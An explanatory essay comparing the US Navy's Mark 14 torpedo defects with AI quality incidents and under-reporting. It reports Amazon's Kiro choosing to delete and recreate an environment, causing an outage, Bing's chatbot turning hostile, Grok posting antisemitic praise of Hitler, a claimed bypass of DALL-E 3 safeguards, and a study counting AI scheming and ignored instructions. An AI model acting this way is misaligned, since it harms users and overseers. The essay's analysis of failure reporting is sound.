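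The magnetic exploder hid many of these failures. If it fired early, the torpedo never reached the hull, and if it fired correctly beneath the ship, the contact exploder wasn't needed. Switching it off made every successful attack depend on the contact exploder, so duds became much easier to notice. The *Tinosa*'s attack in July 1943 and the trials that followed in Hawaii finally isolated the fault.

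The Bureau had received some warning of the duds, and before the end of 1942 it recommended a stronger spring for contact shots. But according to the official history, it was too busy with production and the earlier problems of deep running and premature explosions to see how serious the reported duds were.

### Why a correct fix can increase complaints

Suppose crews fire 100 well-aimed torpedoes, and 80 run too deep to touch their targets. Of the 20 that strike, half are duds, so the crews report 10 explosions and 10 duds. The Navy then corrects the depth, and 80 of the next 100 torpedoes strike. With the same contact exploder, the crews now report 40 explosions and 40 duds. As in this invented example, a useful correction can quadruple reports of duds even though the exploder is no worse.

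Someone who saw only the number of dud reports might conclude that the correction had damaged the exploder, or that crews had started to complain more readily. The share of torpedo hits that were duds would be a better measure of the exploder, because it stays at half throughout. But the Navy could not calculate that share precisely, because crews often did not know whether a torpedo had hit.

Correcting one defect can also leave the result almost unchanged if another remains. If the depth setting were corrected but nearly every torpedo that hit a hull were a dud, sinkings would barely rise. Officials who had blamed the crews for missing their targets could then argue that the depth setting had never been the problem. They would be wrong, because both defects had to be corrected before sinkings could rise much.

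Lockwood and English, who had taken the captains' side, made a different mistake. About six weeks after conceding the ten-foot error in August 1942, the Bureau admitted that the depth control had been badly designed and tested. This satisfied both men, and they refused to believe that the exploder could be defective too, even though premature explosions were coming to light at the time. The depth error was real and could explain a great many misses, so they had a plausible reason to stop looking, but they had not shown that it explained all the failures.

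A useful report should therefore describe symptoms as well as any conclusion about their cause. If a captain reported only that his torpedoes had run deep, his superiors could close the report once they had corrected the depth. A description of what he observed, such as a thud without an explosion or a column of water short of the hull, would still be useful after that correction. The torpedo's speed, depth setting and angle of impact were also worth recording, because they could separate a dud from a miss and show which conditions produced duds. After a correction, the people handling reports need to check whether each original symptom has disappeared, including those the first explanation seemed to cover.

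### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes a comparable problem. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models intermittently made the models' answers worse.

| Fault | Start | Effect and reach | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs; 0.8 percent of requests at first, 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August | Anthropic began the fix on 4 September and finished on 18 September |
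| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | Occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code; affected Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September |
| Error in choosing tokens | 25–26 August | Sometimes dropped the most probable next token; confirmed in Haiku 3.5 and suspected in some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

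The routing error affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server during the period. Each user sends many messages, so even a low error rate can affect a large share of users. Routing was also "sticky", so once a conversation had gone to the wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. As a result, one person could have a consistently bad session while another noticed nothing.

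The faults also varied by platform. The routing error peaked at 0.18 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect either service. People therefore reported different symptoms at different rates, and together their reports looked like random variation.

These faults mostly overlapped in time rather than hiding one another, and nobody had to repair one before another could appear. Sorting reports by model, service and date could have helped to separate them. The torpedo's deep running, by contrast, had made its other defects physically harder to observe.

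In the token error, one defect did hide another. In December 2024 Anthropic found that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token when users set it to choose that token every time, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to calculations that mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numerical precision. They corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

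That exposed a deeper fault. To save time, the system used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and under some conditions the method returned completely wrong results. The workaround had accidentally hidden this. In the torpedo, a defect rather than a repair had hidden the other faults, but in both cases a sound correction made a second fault visible to users. Anthropic then switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

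### Why the evaluations missed them and how users helped

Anthropic's usual benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and limited trial releases did not reproduce the decline that users described. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a faulty token need not ruin the final answer to a test question. Test results also varied enough from run to run to obscure a small decline. Engineers had trouble checking individual complaints because privacy controls limited their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

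The complaints were also hard to interpret. McAllister writes that Anthropic could not at first distinguish the early August reports from the normal variation in user feedback. On 29 August a routine change in how the system distributed work sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. By then, The Decoder reports, developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected Anthropic of secretly limiting the model. Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand. These users were wrong about the cause, but their examples were still evidence of a real decline.

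Anthropic found the faults in stages. It had already reported a problem that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours (Willison, *Anthropic status*, 2025). On 9 September it announced two more faults and said both were resolved, but continued to investigate complaints about Opus 4.1. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults. Three days later it added that the second fault also affected Opus 3. Anthropic's full account (2026 translation) explains that users' reports about Opus 3 had matched the token error the company had already found in Haiku 3.5.

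Lockwood and English had treated the discovery of one defect as a reason to doubt that there was another. Anthropic kept investigating after it announced its first corrections, and found another affected model by following up on the remaining complaints. It also promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

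### The same problem in Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic published a second account of three overlapping problems, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 23 April 2026. On 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to reduce delays. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to write shorter answers, which made the model worse at programming. Anthropic had corrected all three by 20 April.

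Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect again looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its staff nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The instruction about shorter answers passed several weeks of internal tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop only after engineers removed lines from the instructions one by one and ran a wider set of evaluations.

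The bug that deleted reasoning was especially hard to find because Anthropic had also changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning. This unrelated change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers received. A separate internal experiment added to the confusion, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Discarding the reasoning probably also made users reach their usage limits faster, which looked like a second problem. Anthropic says it was able to find and correct the faults because people submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

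A known fault can hide another because developers may blame it for new complaints. In April 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic, posting as bcherny on a developers' forum, checked one user's complaint against data from the sessions. Every request had asked for high reasoning effort, so the lower default effort setting could not explain the failures. The model had produced no reasoning when it invented details such as a software version, while its answers with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to reason at each turn, and said that Anthropic was investigating. That feature is not among the three causes in the company's April account.

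## Explaining failures as operator error

Cherny checked the session data before deciding whether the lower effort setting could explain a user's complaint. The Bureau often explained torpedo failures without a comparable check and usually concluded that the crew had made a mistake.

An operator-error explanation attributes a failure to how people used or maintained a product, not to the product itself. Such explanations are often true, but they need to be tested. Suppose a customer returns a camera because its pictures are blurred. If a technician mounts the camera on a tripod and gets sharp pictures, that is good evidence that the customer's hands shook. The shop has no such evidence if a clerk just insists that the camera is well made and blames the customer's hands.

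The technician has tested his explanation of misuse by naming a particular mistake and showing that the fault disappears without it. The clerk has assumed misuse, because his only evidence for the mistake is the failure he is trying to explain.

### Why the Bureau suspected the crews

Results varied too much from boat to boat for the torpedo alone to explain them. According to the official history on ibiblio, some captains reported hits with more than 60 percent of their torpedoes, while others in the same theatre, with the same equipment, reported fewer than 10 percent. Forty percent of all submarine attacks were made at periscope depth between seven in the evening and six in the morning. In the dark a captain had trouble judging the target's course and speed and seeing what his torpedoes had done. The Bureau also found reassurance in the fleet's own figures, since as late as mid-1943 the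 Pearl Harbor command was reporting hardly any failures of the contact exploder.

Some captains really were poor. Blair's *Silent Victory* (1975), a history of the submarine war that draws on interviews with many captains, traces the problem to peacetime training. Unrealistic exercises had convinced submariners that aircraft and sonar would easily find them, so they preferred to attack from deep under water, aiming by sound. The Navy reprimanded bold captains who got caught in war games, and promoted older officers who followed the rules and kept their paperwork in order. Beach, an angry critic of the torpedo, writes in American Heritage that most of the early captains were "wretched failures", and he blames both the system that produced them and the weapon it gave them.

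But a wide spread in captains' hit rates does not show that the torpedo was sound. Suppose half of all well-aimed torpedoes fail. A captain who aims well 90 percent of the time will hit with 45 percent of his shots, and one who aims well 20 percent of the time will hit with 10 percent. The difference between them is due entirely to skill, yet both would hit twice as often with a reliable torpedo.

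Some captains had also secretly changed their depth settings, so not all of them were using the torpedo in the same way. The officers of *Trigger* tried to fire every shot from 1,500 yards with a setting of six feet, because that combination had worked before. Beach later guessed that the torpedo, which rose and fell as it ran, was near its highest point at that distance. In the records, this kind of advantage looked like better marksmanship.

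### An argument by elimination

According to the history site HistoryNet, the Bureau blamed the failures in early 1942 on the crews' inexperience and mistakes because the torpedo itself did not seem to be at fault. Newport's check firings had shown a depth error of four feet over the first 880 yards, and most attacks took place from about 1,000 yards. The Bureau reasoned that four feet would make little difference against a large warship, and that the magnetic exploder would set off any torpedo that passed beneath a shallower ship.

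Each step rested on something the Bureau had not established. The true error was about ten feet, many of the targets were merchant ships, and nobody had shown that the magnetic exploder worked reliably in the Pacific. The Bureau had reached its conclusion by elimination, so it depended on the tests that had ruled out the torpedo, and those tests were faulty. It had no direct evidence of the mistakes it attributed to the crews.

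The untested exploder also gave officials a reason to reject evidence that torpedoes ran too deep. Beach recalls repeated reports of torpedoes passing harmlessly under ships whose hulls extended below the torpedoes' set depth. Officials replied that the exploder would have fired if the torpedo had gone underneath, so the shot must have missed the ship altogether, which implied that the captain had aimed badly.

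### Mud on the torpedoes, and a gyro set backwards

Before the war, the Bureau had already blamed maintenance for torpedoes running too deep. In 1938 a destroyer command at battle practice off Coronado, California, found that half its torpedoes did not work properly. Many surfaced with mud on their exercise heads, evidently after striking the bottom 90 feet down. After a heated exchange of letters, the Bureau sent a torpedo officer to investigate. He found signs of poor maintenance or rough handling and gave them more weight than the mud. The Bureau continued to trust Newport's procedures for three more years.

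The officer may have been partly right. A steady error of ten feet would not by itself take a torpedo to the bottom in 90 feet of water, so these torpedoes probably had another fault, which bad maintenance could have caused. But evidence of poor maintenance does not show that poor maintenance made the torpedoes run deep. To test that, he could have supervised a careful overhaul of several torpedoes and then fired them through a net. If they had still run deep, maintenance could not have been the whole explanation.

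Matthews quotes an officer's recollection of a second visit, early in 1942, when the Bureau flew out a torpedo expert, a Lieutenant Commander Walker, who drilled the crew rigorously in preparing and maintaining torpedoes. Near the end of the checklist for one torpedo, Walker stepped in to make some checks and told the officer to lock the gyroscope in place. The officer saw that Walker had turned it backwards, which could have sent the torpedo on an erratic run, and corrected it. By this account, Walker pointed out no faults in the crew's procedures. In his report, he nevertheless blamed the submarine crews for all the torpedo problems, and the Bureau repeated that the Mark 14 ran at its set depth.

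Accounts disagree about where this happened. Matthews places it at Pearl Harbor in late January and attributes the story to a senior officer on the submarine command's staff. But Matthews is quoting page 170 of Blair's book, and the quoted words don't include a location. The narrator was also preparing torpedoes himself, which sounds more like a submarine torpedo officer's job than a staff officer's. The details of Walker's embarrassment deserve some caution because they rest on the memory of one man, who was a party to the quarrel.

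If the story is accurate, the more serious failing was how Walker responded to the results of his inspection. He was right to check for bad maintenance, but finding none should have made a torpedo defect seem more likely. According to Matthews, the Bureau's team did no further tests of the Mark 14 at that time.

### Captains who lost their commands

The explanation had consequences for the people it blamed. Blair writes that in the first year and a half of the war, the submarine force removed dozens of captains for "lack of aggressiveness", which was a professional and emotional disaster for them. Cox thinks that some of them deserved it, but notes that faulty torpedoes had certainly not helped. *A New Perspective*, published by the Naval Submarine League, mostly defends the Bureau's later work on exploders, but says that the Navy probably lost competent captains this way and suggests that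 it should perhaps amend their records.

A bad torpedo could also make a captain look timid. Beach describes how men without successes lost confidence, which made them cautious. A superior who read of a hesitant patrol with no sinkings would have seen the lack of aggression he expected. But even captains with excellent reputations failed. Cox cites Dudley Morton of the *Wahoo*, one of the most admired captains of the war, who came back from a patrol in May 1943 with nothing to show for it because of faulty torpedoes. A month earlier, John Scott of the *Tunney* had fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven would have hit, but they exploded too early and only slightly damaged one ship.

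Replacing the captains made it harder to judge the operator-error explanation afterwards. By 1944 the submarines had reliable torpedoes, but they also had younger captains, better radar and new boats. Sinkings rose sharply, and a simple comparison of the two periods cannot show how much of the rise was due to the men and how much to the equipment.

Fear of blame had affected the evidence even before the war. Beach remembers that submarines rarely fired live torpedoes as tests, and that when one did, the Navy was also testing the boat and her crew, so a failure could damage a career. Crews therefore went to extraordinary lengths to make the torpedo work, far beyond anything possible in combat, and did not want to study the results objectively. In wartime the same fear led captains to hide their depth settings and the fact that they had disconnected exploders. This left the Bureau with fewer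 honest reports for testing its belief that the crews were at fault.

Resentment also distorted the crews' view of the Bureau. According to the official history on ibiblio, some captains believed that the Bureau defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss". The Bureau's historians consider this attitude only partly justified. In his article for the Naval Submarine League, Milford likewise finds that submariners exaggerated their own part in solving the problems and belittled Newport's.

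### How many misses should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far a run of misses should shift the opinion of someone who starts out trusting the torpedo:

new odds that it is sound = old odds × (chance of a miss if sound ÷ chance of a miss if defective)

Suppose an officer is initially 95 percent sure that the torpedo is sound, which is odds of 19 to 1. He expects a sound torpedo to miss half the time, because a moving ship is hard to hit, and a defective one to miss 90 percent of the time. Each miss then multiplies his odds by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. After five misses his odds are about even, and after ten they are about 19 to 1 that the torpedo is defective.

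A hit is five times as likely with a sound torpedo as with a defective one (0.5 against 0.1), so one hit offsets the evidence from nearly three misses. This fits Beach's remark that officials in Washington were harder to convince because the torpedoes sometimes worked.

The calculation also requires the misses to be independent. Torpedoes fired together on the same estimate of a ship's speed will all miss if the estimate is wrong, so the *Sargo*'s twelve failures on Christmas Eve were weaker evidence than twelve independent misses. Five misses by different captains in separate attacks come closer to being independent.

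Now suppose the officer accepts operator error as an explanation for every miss, however good the shot was. He then considers a sound torpedo just as likely to miss as a defective one, so the ratio becomes 0.9/0.9, or 1. The odds stay at 19 to 1 no matter how many misses he reviews, even though he may feel that he has considered each report on its merits.

Operator error does belong in the calculation, at a rate that depends on the conditions and that the officer settles before he sees the result. In the example, crews aim well half the time, a sound torpedo always works when well aimed, and a defective one works one time in five. Changing only the quality of the aim gives these figures:

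| Kind of attack | Share of shots well aimed | Chance of a miss if sound | Chance of a miss if defective | Misses needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful attack in good conditions | 90 percent | 0.10 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Ordinary attack | 50 percent | 0.50 | 0.90 | 5 |
| Difficult night attack | 20 percent | 0.80 | 0.96 | about 16 |
| Any attack, if crew error explains every miss | not considered | 0.90 | 0.90 | no number is enough |

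The Bureau was right that misses at night were weak evidence against the torpedo, but enough of them should still have counted. On these figures, one miss after a careful attack is as strong evidence as eleven or twelve misses at night, so the Bureau had most to learn from captains who could document a careful attack. The *Sargo*'s last four torpedoes, which her captain fired from a textbook set-up, deserved more attention than her first eight.

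### "Bad prompt", "could not reproduce" and "out of scope"

People who report misbehaviour by an AI system can get similar answers. One is "bad prompt", meaning that the user worded the request poorly or provoked the model. A developer can test this explanation by rewording the request as other users might and checking whether the misbehaviour stops.

"Could not reproduce" means that staff tried the same thing and did not see the problem. A model's answers vary between runs and with its version, settings and the earlier conversation, so a few failed attempts to reproduce a rare behaviour are weak evidence that it doesn't occur. Anthropic's staff could not at first reproduce the Claude Code problems of March 2026, which turned out to be real.

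A team that marks a report "out of scope" means that it does not handle that kind of fault. The team is making no claim about the user, and it may be correct. But unless someone passes the report to the right team, the developer learns no more from it than if the first team had called it false.

### Bing's chatbot and Copilot Designer

In November 2022 a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney, a chatbot the company was testing in its Bing search engine, had become rude. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen. Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023, and within days other people were posting hostile exchanges with it. The AI critic Gary Marcus then pointed to the forum complaint as a sign that Microsoft had been warned.

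Microsoft's Bing team replied in a blog post on 15 February that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that users could provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. The team wrote that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would not encounter it. Two days later Microsoft limited chats to five turns.

There was some truth in this. Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who published the best-known of these conversations, acknowledged that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone. Chat length was also a specific cause that Microsoft could test and control. But holding a long conversation with a chatbot is not misuse, just as a submarine captain did not misuse a torpedo by hitting a ship squarely. Microsoft had identified the conditions in which its product failed, but the fault was still in the product.

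Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, had more technical knowledge than most users and still struggled to get a result. In December 2023, while testing image generators in his own time, he found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. He said Microsoft told him to report the problem to OpenAI, and that its lawyers told him to take down an open letter he had published. He wrote to members of Congress in January 2024. Microsoft said it had investigated and found that his techniques did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image products.

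That was at least a claim about a test rather than an assumption, but it did not settle Jones's wider complaint that Copilot Designer produced disturbing images without any trick. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, reporting that the tool had produced demons and violent scenes for the phrase "pro-choice" and had added sexualised images of women when asked for a car accident. CNBC's reporters recreated such images with the public tool. Microsoft told CNBC that it had internal channels for investigating such concerns and encouraged employees to use them, although Jones had been raising concerns inside the company for three months. Within days of CNBC's story, the tool was blocking "pro-choice" and several other prompts that Jones had reported.

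### When users were to blame and when they were not

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler on the social network X. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. Some users had baited it, but xAI then removed parts of Grok's standing instructions one at a time to find which ones caused the behaviour. On 12 July it reported that a software update had introduced the harmful lines, including an instruction to match the tone of the post that Grok was answering. The tests identified a specific fault that the company could remove, which Musk's first explanation had not done.

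A dispute over an outage at Amazon is harder to settle. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused a 13-hour interruption to a cloud service the previous December by choosing to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon called this user error, because an engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have had. That is a specific mistake, and it explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. A developer who looked no further than that mistake could correct the permissions without examining the tool's judgement.

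In another case, the people running a model were clearly at fault. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that other companies could download and offer to their own customers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the same mathematics problems to the model on different companies' servers. Willison reported that the best hosts scored about 93 percent and Microsoft's Azure scored 80 percent. Microsoft traced its lower score to outdated software that ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so customers who asked for high effort received medium.

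The Bureau had also seen operators get very different results with the same equipment, but the captains it compared had attacked different ships in different conditions and sometimes used settings they kept secret. Artificial Analysis kept the model and the questions the same, so the difference in scores probably came from the hosts, and Microsoft could then look for the specific mistake.

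## Estimating a failure rate from incomplete reports

Artificial Analysis could calculate each host's error rate because it had chosen every question and graded every answer. The Bureau relied on what captains noticed at sea and chose to write down, and AI developers often depend on reports from their users in the same way.

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. The failure rate is how often a product fails. The recognition rate is the share of those failures that someone recognises as failures. The reporting rate is the share of recognised failures that someone reports. Multiplied together, they give the number the maker sees:

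reports per use = failure rate × recognition rate × reporting rate

Suppose undercooked chicken makes 50 of a restaurant's 1,000 customers ill. Twenty of them connect the illness with the meal, and two of those call to complain. The restaurant hears from 0.2 percent of its customers, although it made 5 percent of them ill. The formula doesn't account for false alarms, such as a complaint from a customer who caught a virus elsewhere.

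### Two percent or ten percent

Submariners were convinced that about 10 percent of the torpedoes they fired exploded prematurely. The Bureau concluded from combat reports that the figure was no more than 2 percent. The official history on ibiblio gives both figures and describes the true one as impossible to determine.

The two sides treated these as rival estimates of the same quantity, but both could have been roughly right. If 10 percent of torpedoes exploded early and captains recognised one premature in five, their reports would have shown 2 percent. Other combinations give the same result:

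| True share of prematures | Share recognised | Share of those reported | Share in the Bureau's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | all | all | 2 percent |
| 4 percent | half | all | 2 percent |
| 10 percent | one in five | all | 2 percent |
| 10 percent | two in five | half | 2 percent |

Captains understandably missed some premature explosions. A torpedo that blew up as soon as its exploder armed had obviously failed, but one that exploded 50 feet short of the hull could look like a hit through a periscope. Beach recalls in American Heritage that crews claimed these as hits and could not understand why the ships steamed on. Often the submarine could not stay to watch, and its crew took noises in the water for a ship breaking up.

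When a premature explosion looked like a hit, it went into the records as one. Suppose 100 torpedoes produce 30 real hits and 10 prematures, and eight of the prematures look like hits. The captains would report 38 hits and two prematures, or one premature for every 19 hits, when the true ratio is one for every three.

Claims of success were certainly too high. According to Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*, submarine crews claimed 211 ships sunk in 1942, but a later check against Japanese records reduced the total to 109. Premature explosions do not account for the whole difference, since a ship can survive a real hit, so the recognition rate cannot be calculated from these figures. They do show that the Bureau needed to check reported hits as carefully as reported failures.

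The crews' 10 percent was an impression rather than a measurement, and men who had missed had a motive to blame the torpedo. Explosions were also hard to identify from inside a submarine. In October 1942 the crew of *Trigger* heard a distant explosion and thought it might be a depth charge. Moments later one of their own torpedoes, which had circled back, exploded close by.

A modest trial could have narrowed the range. Suppose the Navy had fired 50 torpedoes past a ship, with observers recording where each exploder went off. If the true premature rate were 10 percent, the observers would have had an 89 percent chance of seeing three or more exploders go off early. At 2 percent, the chance would have been only 8 percent. Fifty torpedoes were about nine days' production in 1942, and the Navy could have fired them without live warheads, as it had in the *Indianapolis* trials.

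### Nine failures in more than 1,800 shots

In mid-1943 the Pearl Harbor submarine command sent the Bureau a report that listed only nine failures of the contact exploder. Its submarines had fired more than 1,800 torpedoes in the period and claimed over 600 hits. According to the official history, the reports were inaccurate, and no navy, including the American one, had results that good.

The Bureau could understandably find these figures reassuring because they came from the fleet, which was making the complaints. But the command presumably compiled them from its captains' reports, so they were not an independent check on what the captains had seen.

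Nine failures in 1,800 shots is a rate of 0.5 percent, but most of those shots missed, and a miss does not test a contact exploder, which works on impact. Excluding the misses leaves nine failures and some 600 successes, a failure rate of about 1.5 percent.

Many of the 600 hits did not test the contact exploder either. The magnetic exploder was still in use for most or all of this period, and it set off some torpedoes beneath ships and others short of them. If it accounted for 500 of the claimed hits, the contact exploder would have worked 100 times and failed nine times, a failure rate of about 8 percent.

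Crews probably recorded some duds as misses, because they could easily fail to hear a torpedo strike without exploding. If 60 of the roughly 1,200 recorded misses were really duds, the contact exploder failed in 69 of 169 impacts, or 41 percent. The 500 and the 60 are invented, but both are consistent with the command's totals, so the same report is compatible with a failure rate of under 2 percent or of about 40 percent.

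The *Tinosa*'s attack on 24 July 1943 was harder to misread because the target had stopped and the captain could watch each torpedo strike. Defense Media Network counts eleven duds in that attack, more than the whole command had listed in its report.

### What captains changed or left out

Cox describes captains who secretly disconnected the magnetic exploder and exaggerated the size of their targets. This made patrol reports even less reliable.

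Captains who secretly disconnected the magnetic exploder made it look more reliable than it was. A disconnected exploder could not set off a torpedo early, but an analyst who didn't know it was disconnected would still count the shot as a trial of the exploder. Suppose the exploder fires early in 10 percent of shots when connected, and captains have secretly disconnected it in half of all torpedoes. Only 5 percent of all torpedoes then explode early, and if captains recognise one in five of these, the Bureau sees a failure rate of 1 percent. The apparent failure rate fell as more captains came to distrust the exploder and disconnected it.

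Such a captain also had a motive to say little about duds, since a full account might reveal what he had done.

Other gaps were unintentional. Many patrol reports from the first months of the war did not give the type of torpedo, according to an article for the Naval Submarine League on the submarine *Triton*. Analysts therefore could not always tell Mark 14s from older Mark 10s, whose simpler exploder had no magnetic part. Counting the two together would have made premature explosions caused by the magnetic exploder seem rarer than they were.

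Honest mistakes also damaged captains' credibility. Beach writes that people doubted a captain's word when intelligence showed that a ship he thought he had sunk was still afloat. A premature torpedo explosion could cause this mistake, so the defect helped to discredit the men who might later report it.

### Intercepted messages as a second count

American codebreakers gave the Navy evidence that did not depend on what a captain could see. By early 1943 they were regularly reading Japan's merchant shipping code, and the decoded messages often described the damage to ships under attack. Lockwood (1947), in *Communication Intelligence against the Japanese in World War II*, recalled that an analysis covering many months had established that the magnetic exploders were not working properly. He used intercepts and captains' reports when he asked Nimitz for permission to switch the exploders off.

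In April 1943, John Scott attacked three aircraft carriers, and his crew heard seven torpedoes explode. Depth charges kept him from seeing the results, so he could reasonably have claimed seven hits. The Navy learned how little damage the torpedoes had done only by decoding intercepted messages. *A Presidential Unit Citation for a Failed Attack* (Cox, 2018) puts the explosions about 50 yards short of their targets, three times the greatest distance given in the official history. Cox thinks that Scott's shallow depth settings and the carriers' large magnetic fields made the exploders fire early, and he considers the analysis of this attack a major factor in Nimitz's decision.

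The Japanese officers who sent these messages had no stake in the dispute between the submariners and the Bureau, and they knew whether their ships had been damaged. But the intercepts covered only some attacks, and they stopped whenever Japan changed its codes. Navy regulations required officers to destroy the messages, so nobody could compile a complete record. Lockwood was also arguing for keeping the codebreaking service in peacetime, which gave him a reason to stress its successes.

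Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of all failures, including those on neither list. Suppose captains report 20 premature explosions, intercepts reveal 30, and six are on both lists. The captains then reported one in five of the explosions revealed by the intercepts. If they reported the same share of all premature explosions, there were about 100. Biologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to count animals. It assumes that the lists are independent. If both mostly contain attacks on large warships, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

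### Rare behaviour in an AI model

An AI model can misbehave far more rarely than the Mark 14 failed and still do so many times a day. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 100,000 conversations, and its developer tests it in 10,000 conversations before release. The chance that the behaviour never appears in the test is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

So about nine tests in ten would find nothing. If people hold 100 million conversations a day with the model, the behaviour occurs about 1,000 times a day. Suppose users recognise one case in 20, and report one in 50 of those they recognise. The developer then receives one report for every 1,000 cases, or about one a day. Staff could easily mistake that for an isolated complaint, especially as their own tests had found nothing.

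A report that includes the whole conversation is much more useful than this average suggests, because a behaviour that is rare across all conversations may be common after one particular request. If that request produces the behaviour half the time, staff who repeat the request ten times are almost certain to see it, even though ten thousand randomly chosen conversations would probably not contain it.

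When a test finds no failures, the "rule of three" gives a limit on how common they could still be. With no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The rule comes from asking which failure rate p would leave only a 5 percent chance of a clean result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is a rounded value of 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20. The table applies the rule to tests of different sizes:

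| Test conversations, none with a failure | Chance of missing a 1-in-100,000 behaviour | Highest rate still plausible | Cases a day at that rate, in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99 percent | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 90 percent | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 37 percent | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 5 percent | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

By the same rule, Newport would have needed about 150 shots in a row without a premature explosion to show that the rate was below 2 percent. Before the war, it fired only two live shots with the magnetic exploder, both at the L-8.

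The rule assumes that the test conversations resemble real use and that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader catches only one failure in five, the limit becomes 15/n. Finding no failures in 10,000 conversations would then be compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 667. A shared error could make the test miss nearly every failure, and then no number of clean results would set a useful limit.

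### What public counts of AI incidents measure

Several organisations now use public sources to count AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, recorded 362 for 2025 and 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is a rise of 55 percent, but the database keeps revising its counts, including those for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

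The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that relies more on automation than the AI Incident Database does. AI News reports that the monitor peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, whereas the AI Incident Database averaged about 30 a month in 2025. The difference mostly reflects what each project collects and counts.

The OECD monitor defines incidents broadly. An AI-generated explanation on the OECD site classifies about 850 expected job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident because they follow from outsourcing and greater use of AI. Job losses are a harm, but they do not mean that an AI system malfunctioned. Entries also vary in how many cases they cover. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry about a study of nearly 700 cases.

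That study, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. The researchers looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of a system's users or developers, and also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. They argue that existing databases rely heavily on the news, which favours novel, emotional or deadly events over technical failures. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the cases they found.

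The researchers searched the social network X, where users post screenshots of AI systems misbehaving. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A fast language model discarded 94.6 percent of them, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers counted 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

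The study gave 516 of these 698 the minimum qualifying score of 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. But the experts and Claude saw the same screenshots, so a convincing fake could have misled them all.

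The researchers told the model to choose "mundane error" whenever it was unsure. That rule makes sense for counting scheming, but the total is unsuitable as a count of product failures, because an agent that misunderstands an instruction and deletes someone's photographs has also failed.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so the increase was not simply due to more people discussing the subject. But the study has no figure for how often people used these systems. Developers released several new agents in that period, and if people gave agents five times as many tasks, incidents could have risen fivefold with no change in the failure rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that users may have become more likely to post good evidence.

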